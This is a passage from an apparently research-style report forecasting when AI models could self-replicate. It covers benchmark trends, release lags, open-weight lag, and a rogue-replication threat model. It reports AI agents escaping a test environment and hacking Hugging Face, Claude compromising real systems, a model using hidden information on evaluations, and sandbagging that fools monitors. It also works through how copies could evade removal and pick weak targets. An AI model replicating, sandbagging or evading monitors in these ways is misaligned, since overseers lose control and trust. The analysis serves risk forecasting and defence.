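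GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on each simulated device instead of copying itself, because it takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for those devices. The Korea Times adds that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, where a model of GLM-5.2's size would have to run.

Anthropic then asked when a small model would be as capable as GLM-5.2. It extended the past trend in Epoch Capabilities Index scores for models with up to 30 billion parameters, and the trend reached GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman add that small models able to replicate with their own weights "may be possible soon after" that.

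Even then, replication would be slow. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, setting up a model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter model. It also calculated that two million such devices would together produce about as much output as 40 H100 chips, the data-centre processors that AI companies were buying in 2023. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had about two million at its peak. Tom's Hardware thought this output unimpressive and pointed out that the network traffic would be easy to detect.

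### Whether equal capability means equal replication ability

The projection treats GLM-5.2's index score as the score a model needs to pass. With enough data, the second step of a two-step projection would be a curve relating capability to success, but Anthropic had only one open-weight model that passed and several that failed. If capability alone decides the outcome, the real threshold could lie anywhere between the best failing model's score and GLM-5.2's, so small models might reach it sooner than projected. GLM-5.2's success rate is also uncertain, because four successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

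An error in the threshold has a fairly small effect on the projected date, provided small models improve about as fast as record models do. At 14 index points a year, each point moves the date by 26 days. If small models needed five points more than GLM-5.2, the date would be about four months later.

The more doubtful premise is that two models with the same index score replicate equally well. It has some support, since more capable models tended to do better in the Fudan experiments and the index predicts METR's time horizons well. There is also some support from cyber capability, a more specific measure. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time in Palisade's test, and GLM-5.2 completed Anthropic's test in four trials out of five. These results are consistent with each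 other, but the tests were too different for the similarity to be strong evidence.

The three RepliBench models are evidence against it, because they have nearly equal capability but scored from 37% to 68%. In Palisade's results, Opus 4.6 scored 81% and GPT-5.4 scored 33%, although both were leading models released a month apart. Anthropic needs to compare a very large model with a small one, which is harder than either of these comparisons. Models can reach the same index score with different mixtures of knowledge, reasoning and persistence. Guan and colleagues argued that small models mainly lack knowledge, which a scaffold can supply. In Anthropic's tests, small models did well on single steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them, and a benchmark of short questions might not measure that weakness.

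Anthropic's experiments show how much replication skills can improve while general capability stays the same. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a test in which each new Qwen3.5-9B agent received the notes and error logs of the agents before it. The first generation got a model running on unfamiliar hardware 45% of the time. Later generations succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time, with no further training. Going from 45% to 84% multiplies the odds of success by more than six. On the logistic curve fitted directly to the RepliBench records, the same increase in odds takes about 20 months, though the tasks are different.

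Other kinds of help had no effect. Qwen3.5-9B could consult Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, but couldn't formulate useful questions when it got stuck. So access to a stronger model doesn't replace the ability to diagnose a failure, and a forecaster can't assume that every change to the scaffold will help.

Guan and colleagues' worm is another case of a small model doing more than its general capability would suggest. Clark summarized the method as open-weight models plus a "well-designed harness" (another word for scaffold). Palisade's results also make it hard to justify a single pass mark. Five months before Anthropic published its projection, Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion limit, copied itself in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse, though it had suitable hardware and a named target. Whether small models "can replicate" therefore depends on the test at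 least as much as on their index score.

These objections shift the date in different directions. Better notes and purpose-built scaffolds would let a small model pass before it matches GLM-5.2 on the index. A small model that matches GLM-5.2 on short tests but loses track of long tasks would pass later. The end of 2026 is a reasonable central estimate for when a small model will match GLM-5.2 in general capability, but the evidence doesn't support such a precise date for replication. A measure closer to the task would narrow the range. CAISI's cyber scale, on which 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, could be that intermediate measure for the stages that involve breaking in. Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware, where small models often fail, would need a separate scale.

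Anthropic's deadline is still a few weeks away. Its trend will have held if a model with at most 30 billion parameters reaches GLM-5.2's index score by then. Running that model through the eight-device test would separately check the premise that a model with that score can also self-replicate. If it matched GLM-5.2 on the index but couldn't finish the sequence, the capability forecast would have been right but the conclusion about replication wrong.

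## Released models and the internal models ahead of them

The crossing dates calculated so far are for released models. Internal models reach the same score earlier, and how much earlier depends on the release lag, which is the time from when a model first exists or is used inside the laboratory to when it is publicly released.

### Which date a chart uses

When a laboratory finishes training a model, its staff may already have been using an early version for weeks. Outside testers sometimes get access next. The laboratory then releases the model publicly, and some months later another developer publishes an open-weight model that does equally well. Staff can start using the early version most of a year before the open-weight model is published.

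AISI and TakeOverBench date models by public release, but that date can be ambiguous. OpenAI published results for its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but released the model on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI lists both dates, which are 117 days apart, in the data behind its capability index. An index that rises 14 points a year gains about 4.5 points in that time.

### What the lag does to a projection

If every model comes out a fixed time L after the laboratory has it, then

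internal crossing date = public crossing date − L

The whole curve moves earlier and its slope stays the same. Applied to the logistic fit to the five RepliBench records, lags of three and six months give these dates for internal models:

| Release lag | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | April 2026 | December 2026 | June 2028 |
| Three months | January 2026 | September 2026 | March 2028 |
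| Six months | October 2025 | June 2026 | December 2027 |

The forecaster Ånestrand assumed that internal models are six months ahead of released ones. This gap changes the 95% date by less than the choice between a straight line and a logistic curve, which changes it by ten months.

A lead of several months can mean a difference of only a few percentage points on any one day. On the logistic curve, when the best public model scores 90%, an internal model three months ahead scores 92% and one six months ahead scores 94%. The gap is wider lower on the curve. When the best public model scores 68%, the internal models would score 74% and 79%.

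A lag that changes over time also distorts the slope. Let t be the date when the laboratory has a model and L(t) the lag for that model. The model comes out at t + L(t), so one month of internal progress takes up 1 + dL/dt months on a chart of release dates:

slope by release date = internal slope / (1 + dL/dt)

When the lag between a laboratory having a model and releasing it shrinks, release dates make progress look faster than it is. If the lag fell steadily from six months for GPT-3.5 to three months for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the laboratories would have had the models 2.49 years apart, although the releases were 2.24 years apart. The log-odds of success would then have risen by 1.005 a year inside the laboratories, compared with 1.117 on the chart.

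Extending the release-date curve in that case also assumes that the lag keeps shrinking. The lag would be 17 days by December 2026, when the curve reaches 95%, and negative by the summer of 2027. If the lag instead stays at three months, an internal model reaches 95% at the end of November 2026 and a released one in late February 2027, two and a half months later than the release-date curve projects.

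If the lag between internal models and their release grows, progress looks slower than it is. If the lag goes from three months to six over a year of internal progress, that progress takes 15 months to appear in released models, so they seem to improve at only 80% of the real pace.

Mixing the two kinds of date on one chart causes a similar error. This could affect METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, because the estimate includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thezvi points out that the estimate was about 1.7 without the latest internal models.

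Suppose a chart dates one model by its release in October 2025, three months after the laboratory had it, and another by the end of its training in October 2026. The chart shows 12 months between them, but the laboratory took 15 months to get from one to the other, so progress appears 1.25 times as fast as it was. Even if METR's data had this problem, an acceleration of about 1.5 times would remain, so mixed dates can't explain the whole result.

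### How long laboratories hold models back

Laboratories rarely publish enough dates to calculate a lag, and the dates they do publish mark different events.

| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | Results published, December 2024 | Public release, April 2025 | Nearly 4 months |
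| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version in internal use, 24 February 2026 | Access for selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training ended, July 2026 | Still unreleased, 5 November 2026 | More than 3 months |

Long lags are not new, since GPT-4 was released after a lag of seven months. ARC Evals tested a version of it during that time and published its first account three days after the release. The true lag for o3 must be longer than the table shows, because OpenAI had the model before it published the results.

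Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. Early signs during training were strong enough that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. The model then proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access to a small number of organisations for defensive work. It says its safety policy did not require this decision.

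Six weeks is therefore the lag to a restricted release, and the lag to a general public release has no end date. An alternative is to measure the lag until the public could use a model at least as good. Anthropic's next generation reached the public as Claude Fable 5, whose app appears in a photograph dated 10 June 2026 in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If Fable 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, this lag was at most three and a half months.

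Anthropic released its new model to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. RepliBench includes tasks that involve getting past security measures, so the two versions could well get different scores. A forecast about "released models" needs to specify which version counts.

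METR's study adds three more Anthropic models, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. All three were unreleased when METR published on 5 November, by which time Model 2 had been finished for between three and four months and Model 4 for about two months at most. It isn't clear from the codenames whether Anthropic has since released any of them under another name. Some models are never released, such as one that METR lists as "Unreleased 2022".

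Three months is a reasonable central assumption for the lag between finishing a model and releasing it, with a range from about six weeks to seven months. The cases are too few, and their starting points too different, to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. There is some reason to expect it to grow. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes disputes inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. If laboratories stop releasing their best models, the trend in public scores will flatten while the trend in internal scores continues.

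### Finished models, early versions and prototypes

A company saves many versions of a model during training, and the early ones may be much weaker than the last, so not all of them belong on the internal curve. Anthropic's staff first used an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, but unless stated otherwise, the company's published results come from the final version. Plotting those results at 24 February would make Anthropic appear to have reached that level of ability earlier than it did. The end of training would be a better date, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

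Anthropic also had a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, which it used in some of its risk evaluations. Such a version can score higher on a replication test only because it refuses fewer tasks. Comparing its score with a public model's would then make the internal lead look bigger than it is.

Other systems produced striking results without being on their way to becoming products. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Freedom Bunker repeats Axios' report that he used an unreleased research version. In May, Google DeepMind published its AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI lists as unreleased and without an index score. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were involved when its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

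The Hugging Face incident is the most informative about replication because it involved getting out of a closed environment and into another organisation's computers. But several models took part, and OpenAI didn't specify in its admission what the unreleased one contributed. The mathematical results are weaker evidence because proving theorems doesn't require setting up software on an unfamiliar machine. A laboratory can also build a system for one field or give it far more computing time than a customer would pay for.

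These results show that laboratories have capable systems that the public can't use, but none of them includes a RepliBench score or a date for one. An internal model belongs on the curve once it is finished and general-purpose, and testers have run it on the same tasks as the public models, with the same scaffold and number of attempts.

### The gap in the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder internally, as part of the work behind AI 2027. They started from the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a public model. Because companies might already have had something better internally, they included an estimate of how far public models lagged internal ones: 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months.

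Their distribution is lognormal, which means that the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval:

√(0.25 × 6) ≈ 1.2 months

The forecast gives slightly less than a one in four chance that internal models are more than three months ahead of released ones. The cases from 2026 suggest that this was too low, at least for Anthropic. Correcting it would hardly change the forecast, though. Raising the gap from 1.2 months to six brings the date forward by about five months, which is small compared with Lifland's 80% interval from the same model, 2025 to 2039. A programming error elsewhere in the forecast moved the median by more, about nine months.

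The forecasters also cited the gap between public and internal models as one reason that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The gap could have made more difference here than in the first argument. Lifland put the probability of faster-than-exponential growth at 45% and Jurkovic at 40%. After titotal criticised the reasoning about internal models, Lifland, replying for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed to remove it. They kept their other reasons, such as the idea that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

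They were right to drop the argument. Exponential growth in time horizons is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the slope formula applies there too. If the lag is constant, the internal trend is the public line shifted earlier. If the lag grows by the same amount every year, the internal trend is steeper but still straight. When the public trend is exponential, internal growth can be faster than exponential only if the lag grows by more each year than it did the year before.

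If internal progress were faster than public progress, the lag between internal and released models would soon grow noticeably. The lag has to grow by 1.2 months a year for internal progress to run 10% faster, and by six months a year for it to run 50% faster. At six months a year, it would pass a year and a half within three years. A company could widen the lag this much by no longer releasing its best models, but the documented lags show no such pattern so far.

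### Outside tests of internal models

Forecasters would not need to assume a lag if someone published replication scores for internal models. Outside evaluators now test such models more often than they did in 2023, but they usually publish their results around the time of release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The reports on o3 and GPT-5 are dated the day those models came out, so METR must have tested them beforehand. The report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet came almost six weeks after the model's release.

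Tests tied to a release don't cover models that a company uses only internally. METR tested such models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable internal models they had between 16 February and 16 March 2026, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR ran six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges.

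METR concluded that agents inside a company could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. However, they could not make it highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down. Starting a rogue deployment overlaps with autonomous replication, but an agent inside a company already has some of what it would have to obtain in RepliBench, such as access to computers that can run the model.

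The exercise also gives a rough check on the lag. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, none of the shared models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May 2026. That would put the internal lead at about three months at most. But the documented models include Mythos Preview, which most people could not use, so the lag to general release could have been longer.

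The companies took part voluntarily. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing this, so readers would not have known if a company with an unusually strong model had left. Companies could also have their non-public information removed or made anonymous. They had no right to approve the report itself, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

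METR later studied Anthropic alone in more depth, using about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviews with staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates, and that METR's team disagreed on some points. The study examined the speed of AI research, so it helps estimate how fast general capability is improving but provides no replication scores.

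Testers also need to check internal models' scores for cheating. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR found one unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly used hidden information to complete difficult evaluations. If testers count such runs as successes, the internal model appears further ahead than it is.

The rules on reporting internal models leave companies much discretion. Under its safety policy, Anthropic will cover internal models in its regular risk reports when it determines that they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. When Mythos Preview went into internal use in February 2026, the most capable model in Anthropic's risk report at the time was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview six weeks later, when it announced the model. Some outside reviewers also see passages that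 Anthropic removes from the public version of its risk assessment.

A 2025 California law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries go to officials, so forecasters get no scores to plot from them.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues for assessing companies at regular intervals instead of assessing each model at release. This would also help forecasters. If evaluators ran RepliBench on every company's best internal model twice a year, the dates would no longer depend on when companies release their products, and forecasters would not need to account for the lag between internal and released models.

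### How soon open-weight models catch up

A model released without its weights runs on its company's servers, where the company can monitor it or switch it off. Once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. An agent running on such a model can also copy its own weights. Some replication risks therefore depend on when an open-weight model reaches the threshold.

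In its 2025 Trends Report, AISI estimated that open models lag closed models by four to eight months. It measured the time from a leading closed model's release to that of the first open model that matched or beat it. The lag was four months on a collection of mainstream benchmarks and at most eight on METR's time horizons. AISI suggested that the two lags might differ because developers of open models train harder for well-known benchmarks, or because their models have more trouble with long tasks.

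Several estimates from 2026 fall in or near the same range:

| Test | Period | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI's cyber tests | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
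| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures for early 2026 come from the same scores but use different tests of whether an open-weight model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled datasets, which gives a lag of four months. The lag is six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher.

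The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, with an interval of six to nine months. Epoch AI also warns that its method may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and laboratories don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* estimates a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks.

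Cyber tests are closer to replication than most of the benchmarks in the index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that later passed Anthropic's eight-device replication test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

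DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, shows the same pattern more strongly. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models even then. According to FutureSearch, CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026.

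For a replication benchmark made up of long practical tasks, it is therefore better to assume that open-weight models lag released frontier models by six to eight months, rather than four. On the logistic fit, open-weight models would then score 90% between October and December 2026, and 95% between June and August 2027. If laboratories release models three months after first having them, open-weight models would reach a given score nine to eleven months after a laboratory first has a model that does.

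Epoch AI found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models grew slightly after October 2025, while AISI found that it shrank on cyber tasks. Both 2026 figures come largely from comparisons with closed models released before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly. If the lag is six to eight months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between October and early December 2026.

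## Whether a high score means a model could replicate

The projections so far give dates for benchmark scores. To conclude from a score of 95% that a model could replicate outside a test, a forecaster has to make four assumptions:

1. The benchmark covers every ability that replication requires.
2. A model that succeeds at each part separately can also complete the whole sequence.
3. Conditions in the test resemble conditions outside it.
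4. The score reflects what the model can really do.

At 95%, the assumption about test conditions is the hardest to defend.

### Missing parts and alternative routes

AISI based RepliBench on fault trees, which distinguish events that need all of their causes from events that need only one. A replicating system needs weights, a machine to run them on and lasting access to that machine, but it can get the machine by either paying for one or breaking into one.

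An average score ignores this distinction. Suppose a model succeeds in paying for a machine 30% of the time and in breaking into one 60% of the time. The average is 45%, but if either route is enough and the attempts are independent, the model gets a machine 72% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.4).

A model could also score 95% while failing one of the 20 task families completely. If it fails the identity check, it may find a way to replicate without passing one, but if it can never set up a working copy of itself, it can't replicate at all. A forecaster therefore needs the score for each family as well as the average.

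A benchmark of separate tasks can't test some of the requirements for replication. For example, an agent might do each task quietly enough to escape notice but attract attention by doing all of them in a row.

People can also supply what a model lacks, so a model with a human accomplice could start spreading before its benchmark score is high. AISI thought the identity check would be a significant barrier for models "without human enablers". Experts interviewed by Live Science worry more about criminals using AI agents than about models spreading by themselves.

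### From separate parts to a whole sequence

If a sequence has n stages and a model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the sequence with probability

p^n

If a model succeeded at each of four stages 68% of the time, which is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall RepliBench score, it would complete all four 21% of the time. At 95% per stage, it would complete all four 81% of the time. To complete all four 95% of the time, it would have to succeed at each stage 98.7% of the time.

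The more stages replication has, the less likely a model is to complete them all. RepliBench has four domains but 20 task families. If replication required one success in every family, a model with a 95% success rate in each would complete the sequence 36% of the time.

Uneven scores across stages matter less when the average is high. A model that averages 68% over four stages could score zero on one and 91% on the others, and would then never complete all four. With an average of 95%, the worst case is 80% on one stage and 100% on the rest. That gives an 80% chance of completing all four stages, almost the same as if the model scored 95% on each.

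These figures allow one attempt per stage. Retries raise them considerably:

| Attempts allowed | 68% at each stage | 95% at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| One at each stage | 21% | 81% |
| Two at the whole sequence | 38% | 97% |
| Two at each stage | 65% | 99% |
| Three at each stage | 88% | Over 99.9% |

Retrying a single stage helps more than starting over, because the agent keeps what it has already achieved. But retries are only possible if a failure does no lasting harm. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole run, for instance because a defender notices it. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught passes a stage with probability

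p / (p + d(1 − p))

If half of all failures end the run, an agent that succeeds on 68% of its attempts at each stage completes four stages 43% of the time, and an agent that succeeds on 95% completes them 90% of the time. An alert defender can therefore cancel much of the benefit of retries, especially against a less reliable agent.

If the benchmark score is a pass@10, it already includes retries. On tasks of equal difficulty, a pass@10 of 95% corresponds to a success rate of about 26% per attempt. An agent with only one attempt at each of four stages would complete all four 0.4% of the time.

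Stages can also fail together. Suppose an agent loses track of its task in 32% of runs, failing every stage, and otherwise does everything right. It scores 68% on each stage and completes the whole sequence 68% of the time, because the failures all fall in the same runs. A model that scores 95% on each of four stages completes the sequence in 95% of runs if its failures overlap fully, and in 80% if they never overlap. For a model that scores 68% on each stage, the possible range is 0% to 68%.

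All of this assumes a model does as well on a stage within the sequence as it does on that stage alone. It may do worse, as the small models that Zhou and Freeman tested did. AISI saw a similar problem in biology, where agents could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

Palisade's experiments show how much the weakest stage limits replication. Qwen3.6-35B broke in more than twice as often as its predecessor, but only about one in six of its successful break-ins led to a working copy. A benchmark that tested breaking in separately would have recorded a large improvement, most of which made no difference to replication.

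None of the seven models in AISI's first RepliBench results appears in Palisade's results or among the Fudan team's open-weight models, so outsiders can't check how well scores on the component tasks predict success at full replication. One end-to-end test by AISI on models with known RepliBench scores would replace most of the arithmetic above.

### Weak targets and absent defenders

Most criticism of the replication experiments is about the test conditions. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, said that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he expected the results to look far less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He noted that the researchers had planted the flaws for the agents to find. He still considered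 the research valuable, and thought this was probably the first time a model had exploited security flaws to copy itself to a new server.

Palisade simulated a chain of copies, using the speeds and success rates from its experiments and assuming an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The Decoder reports that Palisade calls this figure an upper limit. Outside the test, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors, and strong defences would stop most attempts immediately.

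However, Palisade expects these barriers to fall, since hacking is one of the abilities agents are improving at fastest. It also expects AI to help defenders, and does not say which side will gain more.

O'Reilly's other objection was to the size of the models. He said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in would be like swinging a ball and chain in a china shop. At one gigabit per second, each transfer would fill the connection for over 13 minutes.

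The objection is weaker for small models. A 27-billion-parameter model's weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 14 if compressed to four bits per parameter. That is still a lot of traffic for many devices. Anthropic lists multi-gigabyte transfers to newly infected devices among the signs defenders could look for, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*.

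Anthropic's study of cheap internet-connected devices drew sharper criticism. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed.

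Kurtzer is right about the first two points. The devices in the network test were open to access, and the model that directed the copying installed a different, smaller model. "No agency" is too strong, because the agent found the devices and completed several steps in sequence on each without human help.

Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged the main limitations, calling their result an upper bound on real-world success and their date a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Tom's Hardware points out that a gap remains because the models that can reliably complete the sequence are too big for the target devices.

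Other experts took the scenario more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that he was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it was reasonable to consider the possibility, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

In 2016 Mirai, a network of hijacked routers and cameras, disrupted much of the internet. It ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. Michael Bailey, who researches internet worms, told Engadget that AI could automate that work and make attacks cheaper, although he didn't think Anthropic had shown this convincingly. He expects even misbehaving agents to struggle against hardened devices.

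The researchers and their critics mostly agree on what the experiments did, but disagree about how long the remaining obstacles will last and how much weak targets matter. The critics' argument about weak targets has a gap, because an agent that chooses its own targets can look for easy ones even if the average company network is much harder to break into than a test machine. If one machine in a hundred were as weak as the test machine, an agent that checked 300 at random would find at least one 95% of the time. That machine would still need suitable hardware, and checking 300 machines might get the agent detected.

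Recent results also weaken the claim that models succeed only against toy targets. In the July 2026 incidents, Claude broke into the systems of three organisations after Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environments connected to the internet, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In December, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardened simulated company network in every completed run, though with safeguards off and nobody responding to the attack.

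A security team that searches for the copies and removes them is now the most important condition missing from all of these tests. A high score therefore shows more about a model's chance of getting onto a machine than about its chance of staying there.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Even on its own tasks, a benchmark can misjudge a model. Weak scaffolds and too few attempts lower the score, as do refusals. If a model refuses equally often on every task, then

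score = ability × (1 − refusal rate)

A model that could complete 98% of tasks but refuses 5% of them scores 93%. Its developer, or someone who has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, may get the full 98%.

Testers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the best. Other researchers have found that a model can underperform on dangerous tasks while doing as well as before on harmless ones, and can fool automated monitors by doing it subtly.

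AISI tried to catch sandbagging with a monitor, which reads the model's output and written reasoning, and with a probe, a classifier that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at all levels of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a complex task with tools, both became less accurate. RepliBench consists of tasks like that, so testers can't rely on either method to rule out sandbagging.

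AISI has found no model sandbagging unprompted. It ran a monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no written reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. When n independent samples contain no case, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, or 0.11% here. If the monitor catches only one case in ten, the limit rises to 1.1%, and the monitor would miss a model that never writes down its intention. For the models AISI tested, sandbagging is therefore a less likely explanation of low scores than the refusals and unfinished work that testers saw.

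If later models started to sandbag, their scores would level off while their general capability kept rising. On a chart of scores alone, this would look like a ceiling. Comparing each model's score with its general capability would help reveal the sandbagging, though refusals would produce the same pattern.

Training on similar tasks raises scores. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret, which makes it hard for a developer to train on them directly. But many RepliBench tasks resemble ordinary work with cloud services and servers, which developers have commercial reasons to train for. The higher score reflects a real gain in ability if those skills carry over to unfamiliar systems, but it is too high if the model has mainly learned what such tests usually look like.

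Testing a model on new tasks of equal difficulty, written after its training, can distinguish real ability from exposure to the old tasks during training. If a model scores 95% on the old tasks but 80% on the new ones, its estimated chance of completing four independent stages falls from 81% to 41%, assuming its score is its chance of completing each stage.

When a model scores 60%, poor elicitation or sandbagging could be lowering its score by up to 40 points. At 95%, they could be lowering it by at most five, while familiar tasks could be inflating it by much more. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skills, and the main question about a high score is whether the skills transfer outside the benchmark.

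### What a lasting population of copies would need

A model that can make one copy of itself may not be able to keep many copies running. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined how AI agents outside human control could grow into a large population that would be hard to shut down. Such agents would need income, computing power and a way to avoid discovery.

METR estimated that if AI agents captured 5% of the market for one common kind of email scam against businesses, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To get computing power, it thought the agents could probably get around basic customer checks, or buy gaming processors, which it estimated made up about 10% of the computing power available for running AI models. The agents could spread over many small sites to avoid discovery. After consulting experts, METR concluded that competent agents could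 probably hide most of these sites.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth, but it relied on estimates rather than an experiment. It assumed that agents would get a 5% share, which they would have to win from human criminals, who can also use AI.

Copies that rent their machines have to earn more than they spend. Copies on hijacked devices don't pay for hardware or electricity, but they may be able to do very little. TechRadar reports Anthropic's suggestion that a worm could sell its output through a freelancing service. At the speed Anthropic measured, Anthropic's 15 TV boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, which would earn about three cents a day at a dollar per million tokens. A copy that slow would have to find far more valuable work than selling text, or do without income.

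Whether the population lasts also depends on how fast defenders remove copies. If the number of copies would double every T days without any removals, and defenders remove each copy after L days on average, the population grows only if

L > T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T

At the speed in Palisade's simulation, defenders would have to remove the average copy within 76 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on cheap devices to take days to double. If doubling took four days, defenders would have almost six days to remove the average copy.

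Slower spread would also produce less suspicious traffic, so defenders might take longer to notice it. Anthropic still thinks this trade-off between stealth and speed favours defenders. It suggests that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and limit those customers to a short list of safe websites. Engadget says this approach worked very well against Mirai.

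## Dated forecasts and what happened

Some forecasters have predicted when replication itself will happen instead of when models will reach a benchmark score. The most detailed attempt is *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, which Alvin Ånestrand published in May 2025. It follows the AI 2027 scenario until mid-2026 and then branches off.

### Ånestrand's scenario

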